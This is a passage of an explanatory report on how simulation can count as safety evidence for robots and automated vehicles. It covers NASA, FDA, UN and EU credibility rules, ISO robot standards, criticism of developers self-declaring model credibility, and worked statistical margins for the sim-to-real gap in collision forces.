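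| Evidence besides the simulation | Model's influence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | Controlling | Red |
| Ample tests of similar arms | Significant | Red |
| Ample tests of similar arms, limited tests of this one | Moderate | Yellow |
| Some tests of this arm in its real environment | Minor | Yellow |
| Ample tests of this arm in its real environment | Negligible | Green |

A red rating means the project should follow the whole standard, while a yellow rating leaves the decision to managers and NASA's technical authority. If an injury could be permanently disabling or fatal, the rating never drops below yellow, however many physical tests there are.

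NASA's consequence scale measures only how bad an outcome would be. The FDA recommends also considering how likely it is, which makes sense but is risky for a robot developer. If the estimate that hands rarely get in the robot's way comes from the simulator under review, the developer is using the simulator's own output to argue that the simulator needs less checking.

### What the rules require of a simulator

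| Rules | Main demands on simulation | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-STD-7009B, for NASA's models | Verification, validation, and records of uncertainty and limits | Current version dates from March 2024 |
| FDA guidance, for medical devices | Evidence in proportion to risk, and a credibility report | Final since November 2023, as recommendations |
| UN rules, for automated driving | Evidence that the simulation tools are credible, combined with track and road tests | Adopted in June 2026, with guidance still in draft |
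| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for automated vehicles | Evidence on the tools and the team's experience, with traceable documentation | Dates from 2022 |

NASA developed its standard partly in response to the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle accident. Several requirements in an earlier version called only for documentation. According to NASA's software handbook, a team that had done nothing could comply by clearly saying so. The 2024 version requires that models be verified and validated, and that the conditions under which a model matched reality be recorded so users can tell when they are working outside those conditions.

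NASA rates a simulation's validation from 0 to 4. For a robot arm, level 2 would mean that simulated forces agree with measurements on a similar arm. Level 3 would require measurements on the arm itself in a representative setting, and level 4 would require them in the real work cell across its full range of operation. At level 4, the simulator mainly fills in the gaps between measurements.

NASA's minimum requirement for agreement between simulated and measured results is some overlap between their uncertainty ranges, so agreement can mean very little unless the project defines it further. Suppose the simulator predicts 230 ± 30 newtons and the measurements give 290 ± 35. The ranges overlap between 255 and 260 newtons, but the average measured force is above the limit for a free hand and the predicted force is well below it. NASA leaves stricter criteria to each project, and a safety claim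 clearly needs them.

FDA's guidance covers only models based on physics or other first principles. A physics engine that calculates collision forces would be the right kind of model, but a world model that learned from video would not. In a hybrid, such as a physics engine with a learned motor model, the guidance applies only to the physics. A separate FDA document on AI in drug development starts with the same three steps (question, context of use and risk), so the same approach can extend to learned models. It is harder to find evidence that a learned model is right in situations missing from its training data.

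The newest rules are from the UN, whose vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two, UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicle approval by authorities. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries can also use if manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as in the United States.

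The global regulation requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and to keep monitoring vehicles after they go on sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules. Manufacturers must also present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold.

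The January draft already required manufacturers to show that their simulation tools, track tests and road tests were credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An amendment proposed on June 10 would also require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. How strictly authorities will judge this evidence is still unclear. The UN's guidance on interpreting the rules was due for further revision in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

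Regulators are also considering simulation as a substitute for individual physical tests. In November 2025, France proposed a UN guideline on virtual testing for vehicle approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *RE3*, 2025). A later UN workshop discussed virtual testing as an optional alternative, but the necessary credibility levels and safety margins remain unresolved, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### What robot standards accept

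ISO 10218-2:2025 relies on measured forces and pressures for contact between robots and people. Engineers can use the speed formula or a simulator to plan the robot's movements and choose test points, but a calculated force doesn't replace the measurement. In V&V 40 terms, this limits the model's influence.

With a learned policy, however, the simulator may have more influence than it seems, because engineers also use it to choose which collisions to measure. The developer should justify that use too, but robot standards don't seem to have a counterpart to V&V 40 that explains how to do this.

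The standards also barely cover the decisions that lead to a collision. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, found that most existing standards barely address autonomy or uncertainty, if at all. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, similarly write that the current robot standards ISO 10218:2025 and ISO 13482:2014, which covers personal care robots, evaluate physical matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot recognizes when it shouldn't act. They add that research benchmarks, including SIMPLER, don't produce certificates that a hospital or regulator can rely on.

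The rules for legged robots are even less settled. Eide and Holt list ISO/CD 25785-1, which covers mobile robots that have to balance actively, as still in development in September 2026. "CD" stands for committee draft, so the requirements may change. Until the standard is final, humanoid developers can't use it to establish which falls to test physically or whether simulated falls count.

Eide and Holt's own proposal relies on supervised work at the site where the robot will operate. For one level of autonomy in places such as hospitals, they suggest at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. Simulated hours would not count. But 400 hours are too few to show that a robot meets this limit. Even with no interventions, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Eide and Holt acknowledge that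 they haven't validated their thresholds empirically, and their company has a commercial interest in certification.

### The dispute over self-declared credibility

Simulation is worth accepting as evidence because some important questions are hard to answer any other way. Pathmanathan gives the example of a metal implant that heats up during an MRI scan. Researchers can't easily measure the damage in patients, but they can validate a model of the heating on a test bench. A robot developer could similarly validate a collision model on a measuring device, then use the model to simulate many more collisions than anyone could stage. The UN's combination of virtual, track and road tests follows the same reasoning, with simulation covering many situations and physical tests checking some of them.

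Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, accept that simulation is useful and cheaper than physical tests for complex systems, but object to how engineers establish its credibility. They reviewed five approaches, including NASA's standard and the EU regulation, and concluded that these rely largely on what developers report about their own models, with few ways to check it independently. Models from suppliers are a particular problem because suppliers often deliver them as compiled files to protect their know-how, so a robot maker can run the models but can't inspect the equations.

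This criticism is justified for NASA's standard, which gives its highest review rating only to models that have passed an independent review but doesn't require any review. It applies less to the FDA, whose guidance the paper doesn't cover. FDA staff can question and reject a manufacturer's evidence, although the manufacturer still chooses most of the tests. A shared rating scale, such as the one in prostep ivip's industry white paper *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), can help engineers explain a model's quality to managers, but it doesn't verify the supplier's claims.

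An inexpensive check would be for the supplier to submit predictions before an independent tester chooses the collisions to measure. At the pace of Kirschner and colleagues' measurements, testing ten points would take about a day. Even if all ten predictions were accurate, the model could still be wrong for up to about 26% of collisions, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The test would quickly expose a bad model, but it couldn't show that a model is reliable enough to use for assessing rare harm.

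Barbedienne and colleagues' other objection is that credible component models don't necessarily make a credible combined model. Suppose a robot maker combines one supplier's model of the arm's speed, another's model of its effective mass and a third's model of contact stiffness. Together they predict a force of 120 newtons on a trapped hand, below the limit of 140. If one of the three real values is 10% higher than predicted, the force is at most 132 newtons, but if all three are 10% higher, it is 145 newtons, which exceeds the limit.

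Errors can also arise between the models. Suppose the contact sensor and the brake are each modeled perfectly, but the simulation omits the 10 milliseconds a message takes to travel between them. An arm moving at 0.1 m/s travels another millimeter in that time. With a stiffness of 75 N/mm, this adds about 75 newtons, more than half the limit for a trapped hand. AdvaMed, a trade group for medical-device makers, raised a related concern when it asked FDA for guidance on making sure that several models work as a whole, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

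In a review, Barbedienne and colleagues compared several ways to measure how much each component model affects the final result. Standard sensitivity analysis varies individual parameters, so it doesn't directly show the influence of a whole model. Removing a model, as researchers do with parts of a neural network, leaves the models that depend on it without inputs. They suggest replacing it with a simpler or deliberately worse version instead, though they didn't test this. In the example, an engineer could make the sensor model respond 10 milliseconds later and see how much the force rises. This would show which component needs the most careful validation, but it can't reveal an effect that no model includes.

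Paired trials, which compare simulation with physical tests of the complete robot, measure the total error, so separate credibility ratings don't have to be combined. But they require the expensive and dangerous physical testing that simulation was meant to reduce. A reasonable compromise is to validate the components first, then use physical trials for situations where the components interact, such as contact during braking.

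### Making the gap part of the safety argument

A safety case can treat the sim-to-real gap as a claim that needs its own evidence. For the hand, the argument would be

highest simulated force + largest credible underestimate ≤ permitted force

Suppose engineers simulate 59 randomly chosen collisions with a free hand, repeat them with the real arm and a measuring device, and find that the simulator underestimates the force by at most 60 newtons. They can then be 95% confident that it underestimates by more than 60 newtons in no more than 5% of such collisions. To stay within the limit of 280 newtons, the developer would accept simulated forces of up to 220 newtons.

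This claim is much weaker than saying that collisions never exceed the margin, because up to one in 20 still could. Reducing that to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 pairs. The measurements no longer apply if the robot or simulator changes. The developer also needs evidence, perhaps from a systematic search, that the simulated set includes the worst collisions, and evidence that the safety controller reacts as fast on the real robot as in simulation.

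Dong and colleagues developed a framework for making such arguments about learned components. It divides a safety target for the whole system into requirements for its parts and states the supporting claims as probabilities, since nobody can show that a neural network makes no mistakes. They tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. An argument based on simulated tests of a robot would also need explicit claims about the connections between parts, or it would repeat the mistake that Barbedienne and colleagues warn about.

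The evidence in such an argument varies in strength. Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence, and list sim-to-real safety evidence as a research direction. A proof that a controller limits the arm's energy is formal, but it holds only if its assumptions about the arm are true. The 59 pairs are statistical evidence, while a few successful demonstrations are only empirical. If the argument combines four statistical claims at 95% confidence each, the overall confidence may be as low as 80%.

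Dong and colleagues also suggest that developers keep estimating the key quantities while the robot is in operation. The robot could record the force of every contact and compare it with the simulator's prediction for the same speed and pose. The safety case limits how often the simulator may underestimate the force by more than 60 newtons. If the simulator exceeds that limit, the developer should withdraw the claim and slow the robot until engineers have found the cause.
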